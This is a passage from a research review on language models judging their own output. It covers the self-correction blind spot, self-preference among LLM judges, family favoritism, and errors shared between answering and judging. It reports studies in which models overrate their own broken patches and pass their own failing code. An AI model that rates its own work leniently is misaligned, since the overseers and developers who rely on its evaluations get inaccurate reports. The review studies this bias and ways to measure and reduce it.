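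Dividing by the accuracy in the user's turn adjusts for errors that the model doesn't know how to correct, but the resulting ratio doesn't show how many errors the model corrects in total. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% has the same blind spot as one whose accuracy falls from 10% to 5%.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors added by GPT-4.1, and 448 mathematics solutions with real errors made by language models. The table gives average accuracy, and its last two columns show accuracy when Tsui adds a word after an error in the model's own turn.

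| Errors | In the user's turn | In the model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" | Model's turn, then "But" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 92.2% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 61.1% |
| Real errors in solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 43.0% |

Most companies don't let outsiders write the beginning of a closed model's reply, so Tsui could test only two closed models. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Sonnet reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in Sonnet's own turn.

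However, the two conditions differ in more than the error's position. A user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3 invites the model to correct it, but nothing prompts the model to check a sentence in its own unfinished reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the order of the turns, and therefore makes claims about conversational role rather than authorship.

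### Asking for the same check each time

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem by asking the model to audit its reasoning in every condition. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's reasoning. The control condition had only that copy, while the others added a second copy in a user's message, a tool's output, or a block labeled as stored memory. They then counted how often the model pointed out the error.

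In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, an outside copy raised this share significantly, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the wrong claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when the claim also appeared in the memory block.

Repetition alone can't explain the change. Putting the second copy of the claim inside Qwen2.5 72B's reasoning raised the share of cases in which it pointed out the error by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. Qwen pointed out the error in 16.7% of cases with no second copy, 40% when plain markup surrounded the copy, and 70% when the copy was in the memory block, so some of the gain came from setting the claim apart from the text around it.

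The experiment used only 30 problems per combination, and the model had already failed to correct itself on all of them. It also measured whether a model points out an error, which is different from getting the answer right. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, and adding an outside copy had little effect on final answers.

In a separate test, the position of a claim had a much larger effect on final answers. The researchers inserted wrong claims into problems that Qwen had solved correctly. Qwen's final answers adopted about 83% of the claims placed in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of those from an outside source. For claims from one such source, a memory, the share rose from 3.3% to 70% when the prompt told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

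### Adding "Wait"

Adding "Wait" after an error in the model's own turn reduced the blind spot Tsui measured by 89.3% on average, from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" gives no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these mistakes.

However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, as "Are you sure?" often does. A developer who added "Wait" to every reply would need to know that rate as well as how often it leads the model to correct an error.

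Chen and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from the change of role and that "Wait" is incidental. In their experiment, a user's message that repeated the wrong claim without "Wait" did at least as well as one with it in ten of the twelve combinations. But both messages came from the user, so the result suggests only that "Wait" adds little once the role has changed. When Tsui added "Wait" to the model's own turn and changed nothing else, it worked without a change of role.

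### Errors that models make naturally

The 64.5% average comes from errors that someone inserted, many of which the model would never have made. Tsui also collected errors that small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had made and left uncorrected on mathematics and factual questions. The formula doesn't work for these errors because, by definition, the model corrected none of them in its own turn, so Tsui moved each error into a user's message and counted how many the model then corrected. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%, depending on the model and the set of questions. On one mathematics benchmark, leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the share to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

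Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model knew enough to catch. The model may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or had it and failed to use it. It might also have fixed some of the answers it did correct on a plain second attempt, without the change of position.

For these models, then, moving mistakes out of the model's turn would still leave about 89% to 96% of them uncorrected. The much larger blind spot figure measures how position affects errors that a model can usually fix, and gives little indication of how common such errors are. Changing position was more likely to help with GPT-5's patches, because GPT-5 could already tell broken patches from working ones at baseline. It also only had to rate the patches, which can be easier than repairing them. Other studies tested starting a new conversation as a remedy, but how much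 this can help depends on whether the judge can recognize the mistake.

### Explanations and what they predict

Tsui's main explanation is training data. Models learn to answer from examples that people have written or approved, which are usually polished and contain few mistakes followed by corrections. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several training sets. The typical example had none in five ordinary sets, but in two sets of text from reasoning models it had 30 in one and 170 in the other.

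If this explanation is right, training on corrections should shrink the blind spot. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematics problems even though more than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so it had probably learned a general habit of correction. But the percentage slightly overstates the improvement, because the model also got worse at correcting errors in the user's turn. On the trivial questions, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 61.9% when the error was in the model's own turn, but fell from 79.7% to 67.8% when it was in the user's. The blind spot on these questions went from 83% to 9%, but would have fallen only to 22% if accuracy in the user's turn had stayed the same.

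The explanation also predicts that reasoning models will have little or no blind spot, which is what Tsui found. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on 600,000 reasoning examples was slightly better at correcting mathematics errors in its own turn than in the user's. Training data explains the lenient ratings much less well. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and still overrated its own broken patches, so learning to correct itself mid-calculation evidently didn't teach it to rate a finished patch fairly.

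Another explanation is that the model internally represents who is speaking, and that this representation affects whether it corrects errors. Tsui compared the internal activity of two small models when the same error appeared in the model's turn and in the user's, and used the average difference to define a direction from one state to the other. Tsui then shifted the model's activity along this direction, toward its state when a user is speaking, while leaving the error in the model's own turn. Llama's accuracy on the school mathematics problems rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, about halfway to the 65.2% it reached when the error was in the user's turn. A random shift of the same size gave only 2.8%. "Wait" barely moved the model's activity along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

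In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar record in 25 open models. They placed the same neutral text in an assistant turn, a user turn or a system message, which usually holds a developer's instructions. In 13 models, internal activity clearly marked the assistant's turn as different from the other two. Seven of these models could report which message was theirs. In the six that the researchers edited, removing the mark took away this ability. The mark can depend on small formatting details. When the researchers removed an empty reasoning block from the assistant's turn in Qwen3.8-27B, the probability that the model claimed the message as its own fell from 79% to 10%.

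If this record causes leniency, models without it should show little leniency, and newer versions of a model may differ from older ones. For example, Qwen3.8-27B has the record, but Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same architecture, doesn't. Li and colleagues tested recognition rather than leniency, so this prediction still needs a test. If the record tracks only position, a model should also be equally lenient to any text in its turn, whoever wrote it. Tsui's results with inserted errors fit this second prediction, but the finding that models are most lenient to patches they wrote themselves doesn't.

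Chen and colleagues offer a different account, which they call addressability. On this view, a model can check a claim in its own reasoning but has trouble treating it as something separate that it can name and reject. This account correctly predicts that plain markup around the claim helps even when the role doesn't change. But it can't explain the inflated patch ratings, because the user asks directly about "the above patch" and the model has no trouble identifying it.

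Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and multiply together the matrices that carry it from each step to the next. The spectral radius of the product, *ρ*, is the size of its largest eigenvalue, and tells us whether a disturbance grows or fades when the product acts on it repeatedly. They argue that a model has the blind spot exactly when *ρ* is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" should then work only if the relative size of the disturbance it causes is greater than

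$$\kappa^{*} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Petrova and Vejsiu's theory gives a negative threshold when *ρ* is above 1, which implies that any word should cure the blind spot, even one with no effect on the model. They match the result for "Wait" by setting *ρ* to 0.95, but under their theory there is no blind spot at that value. Their proof first derives that the disturbance must be smaller than the threshold, the opposite of their claim, and then reverses the inequality. They also assume that a user's error reaches the model as text while the model's own error arises inside it, but both errors in Tsui's experiment are inserted text. If the theory held, a developer could use it to predict the blind spot from one number.

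Khullar and colleagues favor commitment as the explanation, meaning that producing an action biases the model's later judgment of it. In one experiment, models rated every option in a multiple-choice question, picked one, and then rated them all again. The chosen option's rating rose, much as in choice-supportive bias. Commitment also correctly predicts that the bias is strongest on-policy, when the model itself produced the action, and that merely telling a model it wrote something has little effect.

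A model has no memory of producing the patch, so any commitment to it has to come from the text and its position. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a possible basis for this in how confidently models predict the next word. Each of five chat models predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own text than when reading another model's. In Llama 3.1 70B, the model the paper examined most closely, confidence was higher still when its own text was in the assistant's turn. This matches the patch ratings, where models are most lenient when their own words appear in their own turn. But the paper measured confidence in the next word, and a model could find a patch entirely predictable and still give it a low rating.

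## Preference for its own text over others'

A model shows self-preference when it rates or chooses its own text above another's. This can happen when a developer puts the same question to several models and has one of them pick the best answer. The judge may then see its own answer next to another model's, usually with no names attached. Self-preference is common, but it isn't always a mistake, since a good model's answers may be better.

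### What a win rate leaves out

Suppose a model compares its own answer with a competing one on each of 100 questions and picks its own 70 times, when its own is better on only 60. At least 10 of those 70 picks are wrong. The model could have picked all 60 of its better answers and 10 of its 40 worse ones, which is 10 mistakes. It could also have picked 50 of its better answers and 20 of its worse ones, which is 30 mistakes, counting the 10 better answers it rejected. The win rate is 70% in both cases, an excess of 10 points.

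Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the excess into the credit a judge gives its worse answers and the credit it denies its better ones:

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-l)$$

Here *a* is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, *h* is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and *l* is how often it does so when that answer is better. The rate *h* measures harmful self-preference, while picking one's own answer is justified when it is better. In the example, *h* is 25% in one case and 50% in the other.

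Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers to reading questions with those of other models. It picked its own answer 73% of the time, though its answer was better in only 66% of cases. Weaker models underrated their own answers.

Because many tasks have no answer key, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares different judges' opinions of the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and then each model ranked all eight unlabeled answers to every question. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven rank it fourth on average, the model has a bias of +2 positions. The table shows five of the eight models.

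| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Bias in positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Opus ranked itself above nearly every rival, but the other judges also put it first, and its bias was below average. The two Qwen models usually ranked themselves below their rivals, so they would look unbiased from their win rates alone.

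Raw scores can mislead too. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of 5 than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher, presumably because it gives all answers low scores.

This method uses the other judges as the standard, so a judge that detects a real merit the others miss will look biased. It also can't show why a judge favors its own answers.

### Recognition

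A model might favor its own writing because it recognizes it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries of news articles by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed a model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked which was better and, in a separate test, which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When shown only one summary, however, GPT-4 rarely said it had written it, even when it had.

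The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised the models' accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it.

Fine-tuning can change a model in many ways, so the researchers ran two checks. First, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks involving the length, vowel count or readability of summaries, and trained some to answer at random or always answer "1". These copies showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference, so fine-tuning didn't seem to raise preference independently of recognition. Second, they checked whether training had improved the model's writing, because the model might then recognize its summaries by their quality and be right to prefer them. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

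Panickssery and colleagues don't claim that this proves recognition causes the preference. Another possible explanation is that training a model to choose its own summary out of two taught it to choose that summary whatever the question. Training on length or vowels wouldn't reveal this, because the right answer in those tasks doesn't depend on who wrote the summary.

### Familiarity

A judge could also favor its own text without recognizing it, simply because models find their own text more predictable. The usual measure of this is perplexity. If a model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the *N* tokens of a text as it reads, the perplexity is

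$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Low perplexity means that the text is familiar to the model. A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and one that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' replies, and had eight of the models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

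To find out why, the researchers compared the judges' choices with people's choices across pairs of replies with different gaps in perplexity. Four of the six open models they examined favored the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, largely regardless of whether the judge had written it. If this is the whole explanation, self-preference is a side effect of a general preference for predictable text.

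The researchers couldn't run this analysis on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because they had no access to its word probabilities. Newer evidence suggests that familiarity isn't the full explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, which a computer can check. For each judge, they divided how often it wrongly passed its own failing programs by how often it wrongly passed unrelated models' failing programs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For nine open models, the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs that each judge found most predictable.

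### Justified and harmful preference

A preference for familiar text does less harm if that text is also better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of the same seven opponent models on mathematics, factual questions and coding, where the researchers could check which answers were right. The judges could also declare a tie. The table shows the mathematics results for five Qwen2.5 models, with sizes in billions of parameters. The last two columns cover only comparisons in which exactly one answer was right.

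| Size | Picked its own answer | Share of those picks that were right | Picked its own answer when only the opponent's was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1.7% | 84.0% | 57.5% |
| 7B | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| 14B | 31.9% | 95.2% | 59.5% |
| 32B | 51.3% | 97.7% | 71.0% |
| 72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |

The larger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were nearly always right. But when the largest model was wrong and its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. A stronger model therefore makes fewer harmful choices in total because it makes fewer mistakes, but it is more likely to choose its own answer when that answer is wrong.

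The trend varies between model families and tasks. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong mathematics answers 34% of the time, about as often as the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. On coding, the link with model strength was weak. Qwen's 86% average is also less reliable than it appears, because it weights all seven opponents equally. Qwen always chose its own answers against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. Weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong, so the 100% rates are probably based on very few problems.

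These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen2.5-32B reason before judging, its harmful self-preference in mathematics fell from 71% to 56%. The figure was 35% for a version of the model trained for long reasoning, but that version was judging its own answers, which differed from Qwen2.5-32B's. The reductions were smaller on factual questions.

Later results on reasoning are less encouraging. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference in some models but often increased it in the Qwen family. Pombal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check whether texts followed simple instructions, such as a ban on commas. More reasoning raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. The ratio can rise even as accuracy improves if a judge's mistakes about other models'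 texts fall faster than its mistakes about its own.

### A baseline for hard questions

If a model answered a question wrongly, the question was probably hard for it. It might then also struggle to tell right answers to that question from wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Measures of harmful self-preference use only questions the model got wrong, so a model that is just poor at judging those answers may appear biased toward its own.

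Roytburg and colleagues built a baseline to separate the two. They took a question that the judge had got wrong, kept the opponent's right answer, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer. This removed the judge's own text from the comparison but kept the question just as hard. They then subtracted the judge's support for the substitute from its support for its own wrong answer.

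In the opening example, one version of the judge picked its own answer on 20 of the 40 questions where that answer was worse. If it would also pick other models' worse answers on 18 of those 40 questions, bias toward its own answers accounts for only two of the 20 mistakes.

The researchers reran four earlier studies in this way, including those by Panickssery and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Mahbub and Feng. They used 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the harmful self-preference. The remaining bias was zero or negative in 44% of the experiments, and it was no longer statistically significant in half of them.

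The summarization results changed most. GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than it supported other models' inferior ones. However, GPT-5 determined which summaries were inferior, and it may not be neutral because it is a later model from the same company.

Much of the remaining bias was in larger models. On factual questions, the excess over the baseline grew steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points in the 3B model to 19.3 points in the 72B model. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave about 54% of its vote to its own wrong answers and about 34% to other models' wrong answers, but this result comes from only 20 problems.

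The baseline is the right test of whether a judge favors itself, but a developer who relies on the judge also needs it to be accurate. A judge that backs a wrong answer half the time is unreliable no matter who wrote the answer. Subtracting the baseline may also remove part of what people mean by self-preference. If a judge overrates predictable text from any source, it will overrate some of the substitutes too, and the subtraction will remove that shared error from the result.

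All of these models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 38.0% of the tests they failed (128 of 337), 20 times the average of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs. The difficulty of the questions can't easily explain this gap.

Strong programmers make subtler mistakes, which could account for some of this. The researchers therefore looked only at tests that both GPT-5's program and another model's program had failed. The ratio was still 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, although each comparison used fewer than 250 tests and the estimates are imprecise. On the simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio was about 1.5, which could be due to chance. Code may be different because the misunderstanding that leads GPT-5 to write a bug can also make it overlook the bug.

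### Telling the judge who wrote what

Telling judges which text is theirs generally has little effect on their ratings, though it should strengthen their preference if they favor the text because they know they wrote it. Models told that they had written a patch usually changed their rating by less than half a point out of ten. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of their medical questions with every answer labeled by model, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15.

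Judges evidently don't need a label identifying their own answers to prefer them. This doesn't rule out recognition, because a label adds no information if a judge already recognizes its answer.

False labels make a better test because what the judge is told then conflicts with what it might recognize. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary falsely labeled as their own. The other set showed no clear change, and neither did Llama 2.

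Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times and then rated all the selections. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could correctly guess which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

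Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at more than a point on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges still differed a good deal, so the near-zero average doesn't mean each was neutral.

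Judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, whether or not the label was accurate. Compared with their unlabeled ratings, judges on the whole raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. The 0.4-point gap is about 7% of the scale, similar in size to the small changes in the patch ratings.

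With ordinary text, most of the preference seems to come from the text itself, and a label saying who wrote it adds little. Labels may matter more when the judge has few other grounds for choosing, as with lists of story ingredients, where there is no right answer.

### Disguising the author

Changing a text shows which of its features a judge responds to. Mahbub and Feng took reading questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and another model had answered correctly. They had a third model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and chose the right answer more often.

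The synonyms do not seem to have made the explanations worse. People who compared 500 of the originals with their edited versions rated them equal in quality, and the same edits had less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers. Rewriting programs in a different style, without changing what they do, also made judges better at rejecting their own faulty code.

The researchers then tried to remove the differences in style completely by having the judge rewrite the opponent's answer in its own words, but judges recognized their own answers more often and chose more of their own wrong ones. With both answers in the same style, a judge could apparently still tell them apart by which one it judged correct. Rewording can't remove this cue, because the judge's task is to choose the answer it judges correct.

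A model's preference for its own style can sometimes outweigh its preference for answers it agrees with. Mahbub and Feng paired the opponent's right answer with the judge's explanation, and the judge's wrong answer with the opponent's explanation. The three stronger models then became more likely to choose the right answer, even though they had rejected it earlier.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was linked to recognition. The nine open models they tested had a self-preference ratio of 1.88 for programs they correctly identified as their own, but 0.72 for their own programs that they failed to identify. However, a model may identify a program as its own because it has judged that the program works. Wang and colleagues found that some models are more likely to identify coding runs as their own when the runs succeed.

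### Models from the same family

Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so a judge may also favor answers from other models in its family. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. This average includes each judge's rankings of its own answers, so Ansari and colleagues don't separate family preference from self-preference. But if judges favored only their own answers, including the rest of the family should have cut the figure to roughly half of the 1.22-position self-preference found for individual models. It didn't fall, which suggests that judges favored answers from the rest of their family nearly as much as their own.

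Pombal and colleagues found that judges differed in how much they favored themselves and related models. They compared each judge's scores for medical conversations with the majority verdict of five large models, and adjusted for how generous the judge was overall. Gemma 3 4B gave itself about 11 extra points on a 100-point scale, and gave its two larger relatives 8.5 and 5.8 extra points. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points but gave GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same company, 1.5 points too few. Neither Llama model favored itself or the other much.

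*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that assess text about images. Among models built on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores measuring how one model judged another showed favoritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong sign that frontier judges were lenient toward models from their own families.

Judges may also favor models outside their own family. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges favor models trained on text the judges wrote. Developers often train one company's model on another's output, so using a judge from a different company doesn't necessarily avoid this bias.

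### Revising its own text

Self-preference can build up when a model repeatedly revises its own work. Suppose a model scores its draft, rewrites it to raise the score, and repeats the process. It will keep changes that raise the score, including some that do so only because they sound familiar. After a few rounds, its score may have risen from 7 to 9 while outside readers' scores have risen only from 7 to 7.5. The draft has improved, but the model now overrates it by 1.5 points.

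Xu, Zhu and colleagues reported in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) that models amplify their bias toward their own text when they refine it. Measuring this bias requires an outside standard of quality. Wataoka and colleagues point out that studies measuring it have often been limited to tasks like translation and summarization, where software can compare a text with a reference version.

The same loop could arise in training if developers reward a model according to its own judgments. Pombal and colleagues expect that self-preference would then make progress stall sooner, because the model would learn to produce text it rates highly instead of doing the task better. They haven't tested this.

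### What reduces the bias

Hiding the authors' names doesn't eliminate self-preference, and disguising the style can make it worse, but the format of the question clearly affects it. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges checked one text against specific criteria, or scored it, than when they chose between two texts. Judges may recognize their own text more easily in a direct comparison, which would fit GPT-4's trouble identifying its own summaries when they are shown one at a time. Criteria made little difference in the medical study, where judges still had to rank the answers. The bias was 1.22 positions with a list of criteria and 1.26 without one.

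A developer can also give the judge a reference answer to compare against. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* reports self-preference both with and without references, so a reference doesn't remove the bias. It did change the size of the bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The evidence for using several judges is stronger. Pombal and colleagues combined five models from different families and took the majority verdict on each test of a program. For GPT-5's programs, the self-preference ratio fell from 20 with GPT-5 alone to 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. GPT-5's ratio probably remained high partly because its mistakes are hard for any judge to spot. On the simple instructions, the panel made no statistically clear difference for any of its members.

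It isn't clear which judges make the best panel. Pombal and colleagues conclude that the judges' accuracy matters most. Across nearly 2,500 possible panels, they found that those with more accurate members had higher average ratios, but they averaged the members' individual ratios instead of measuring the panels' verdicts. No choice of members is likely to remove the bias completely, because judges from different families also make some of the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes. Even on tests that every model's program had failed, where "pass" was always the wrong verdict, the judges agreed with each other more often than would be expected by chance.

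## Agreement with itself and shared errors

A judge can approve a wrong answer without favoring its author. Suppose a model writes a patch that wrongly assumes a library function returns a sorted list. When the same model reviews the patch, it makes the same assumption and misses the error. Starting a new conversation or hiding who wrote the patch wouldn't help, because the error comes from the model's faulty knowledge of the library.

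In a made-up example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The same model then judges each answer by attempting the question again and approving the answer if the two match. It approves 63 of the 70 right answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones.

By comparison, a judge that is also right 70% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the actor's, agrees with 70% of the actor's 70 right answers, or 49. It errs on 30% of the 30 questions the actor got wrong, or nine. If it picks the same wrong answer as the actor one time in three, it approves three of those nine.

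| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that are right | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt by the same model | 63 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 78% | 7 |
| Equally accurate judge with independent errors | 49 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 94% | 21 |

The second attempt lets 60% of the errors through, and its approval raises the chance that an answer is right only from 70% to 78%. The independent judge makes almost as many bad decisions, 24 compared with 25, but it approves fewer wrong answers and rejects more right ones. That is preferable if an approved error does serious harm, but not if a person then has to look through 48 rejected answers instead of 19.

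Researchers use "self-consistency" to mean either agreement among a model's repeated answers or agreement between its answers and its judgments of them. Developers treat each kind as a sign that an answer is right.

### Agreement among repeated answers

In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and a program returns the most common answer. This works when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. For example, if four of ten answers are right and the other six are all different, the program returns the right answer, but if those six are identical, it returns the wrong one, and more attempts make that outcome more certain.

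Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so a program can't simply count them. Semantic entropy gets around this by comparing meanings. In the version that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes, the model answers five times, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy is then

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*. Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a split of three and two gives 0.67, and five different meanings give 1.61. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

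Neither method can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, because models often repeat a misconception with confidence.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such mistakes by comparing a model's most likely answer with 15 random samples. It called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. On science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied but 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The low figure follows almost from the definition, since a self-consistent error has no entropy to detect. Direct self-judgment, in which the model is asked whether its answer is true, is a more informative test. It also worked less well on self-consistent errors,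 with an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.76 for the others.

Larger models don't seem to make fewer stable errors, meaning errors that recur when the same question is sampled repeatedly. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while stable errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling would therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow.

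Even for a strong model, high agreement among repeated answers can be a poor guide to whether they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts per question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, but was wrong in only 36% of the cases where it did.

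Some of this agreement may have come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions. Agreement still helped save computation, since a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

Reasoning makes errors rarer but more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had two Qwen3 models answer each problem eight times with their reasoning mode on and eight times with it off. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If *n* answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer *a*, this is

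$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, six wrong answers that split four and two give (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. Reasoning raised the average for all ten pairings of a model with a benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on the graduate-level science questions.

This didn't make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. But a person who relies on disagreement among the answers to find the remaining errors will see less of it. Althoubi tried weighting the votes by the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain majority vote.

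### Agreement between answering and judging

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* to introduce a measure of how often a model's judgments match its answers. A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, so in some tasks they sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, which the model should then reject. In other tasks, the model had to pick its own answer from two shown in random order. Random judgments would score 50% on either kind of task. GPT-4 averaged 76%, with 95% on trivia questions and 62% on arithmetic puzzles.

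A model that answers "16" and then confirms that answer is consistent even if the answer is wrong. Training for consistency can still help. The same researchers had Alpaca-30B, an early open model, answer questions and judge its answers, then trained it on the pairs where answer and judgment agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and its judgments became more accurate.

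A later experiment showed that training a model to agree with itself can make it less accurate. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compared how likely a small model, Gemma 2 2B, was to give each possible answer with how strongly it endorsed that answer when asked. The model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it said no when asked whether olives are fruit. The researchers trained it to endorse an answer more strongly the more likely it was to give that answer. On category questions like the olive example, the correlation between likelihood and endorsement rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the AUROC of the model's judgments fell from 0.97 to 0.94. On a test of word substitution, its judgments hardly changed, while the accuracy of its answers fell from 78% to 51%. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) instead trains the answers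 to match the judgments, which makes more sense when the judgments are the more reliable of the two.

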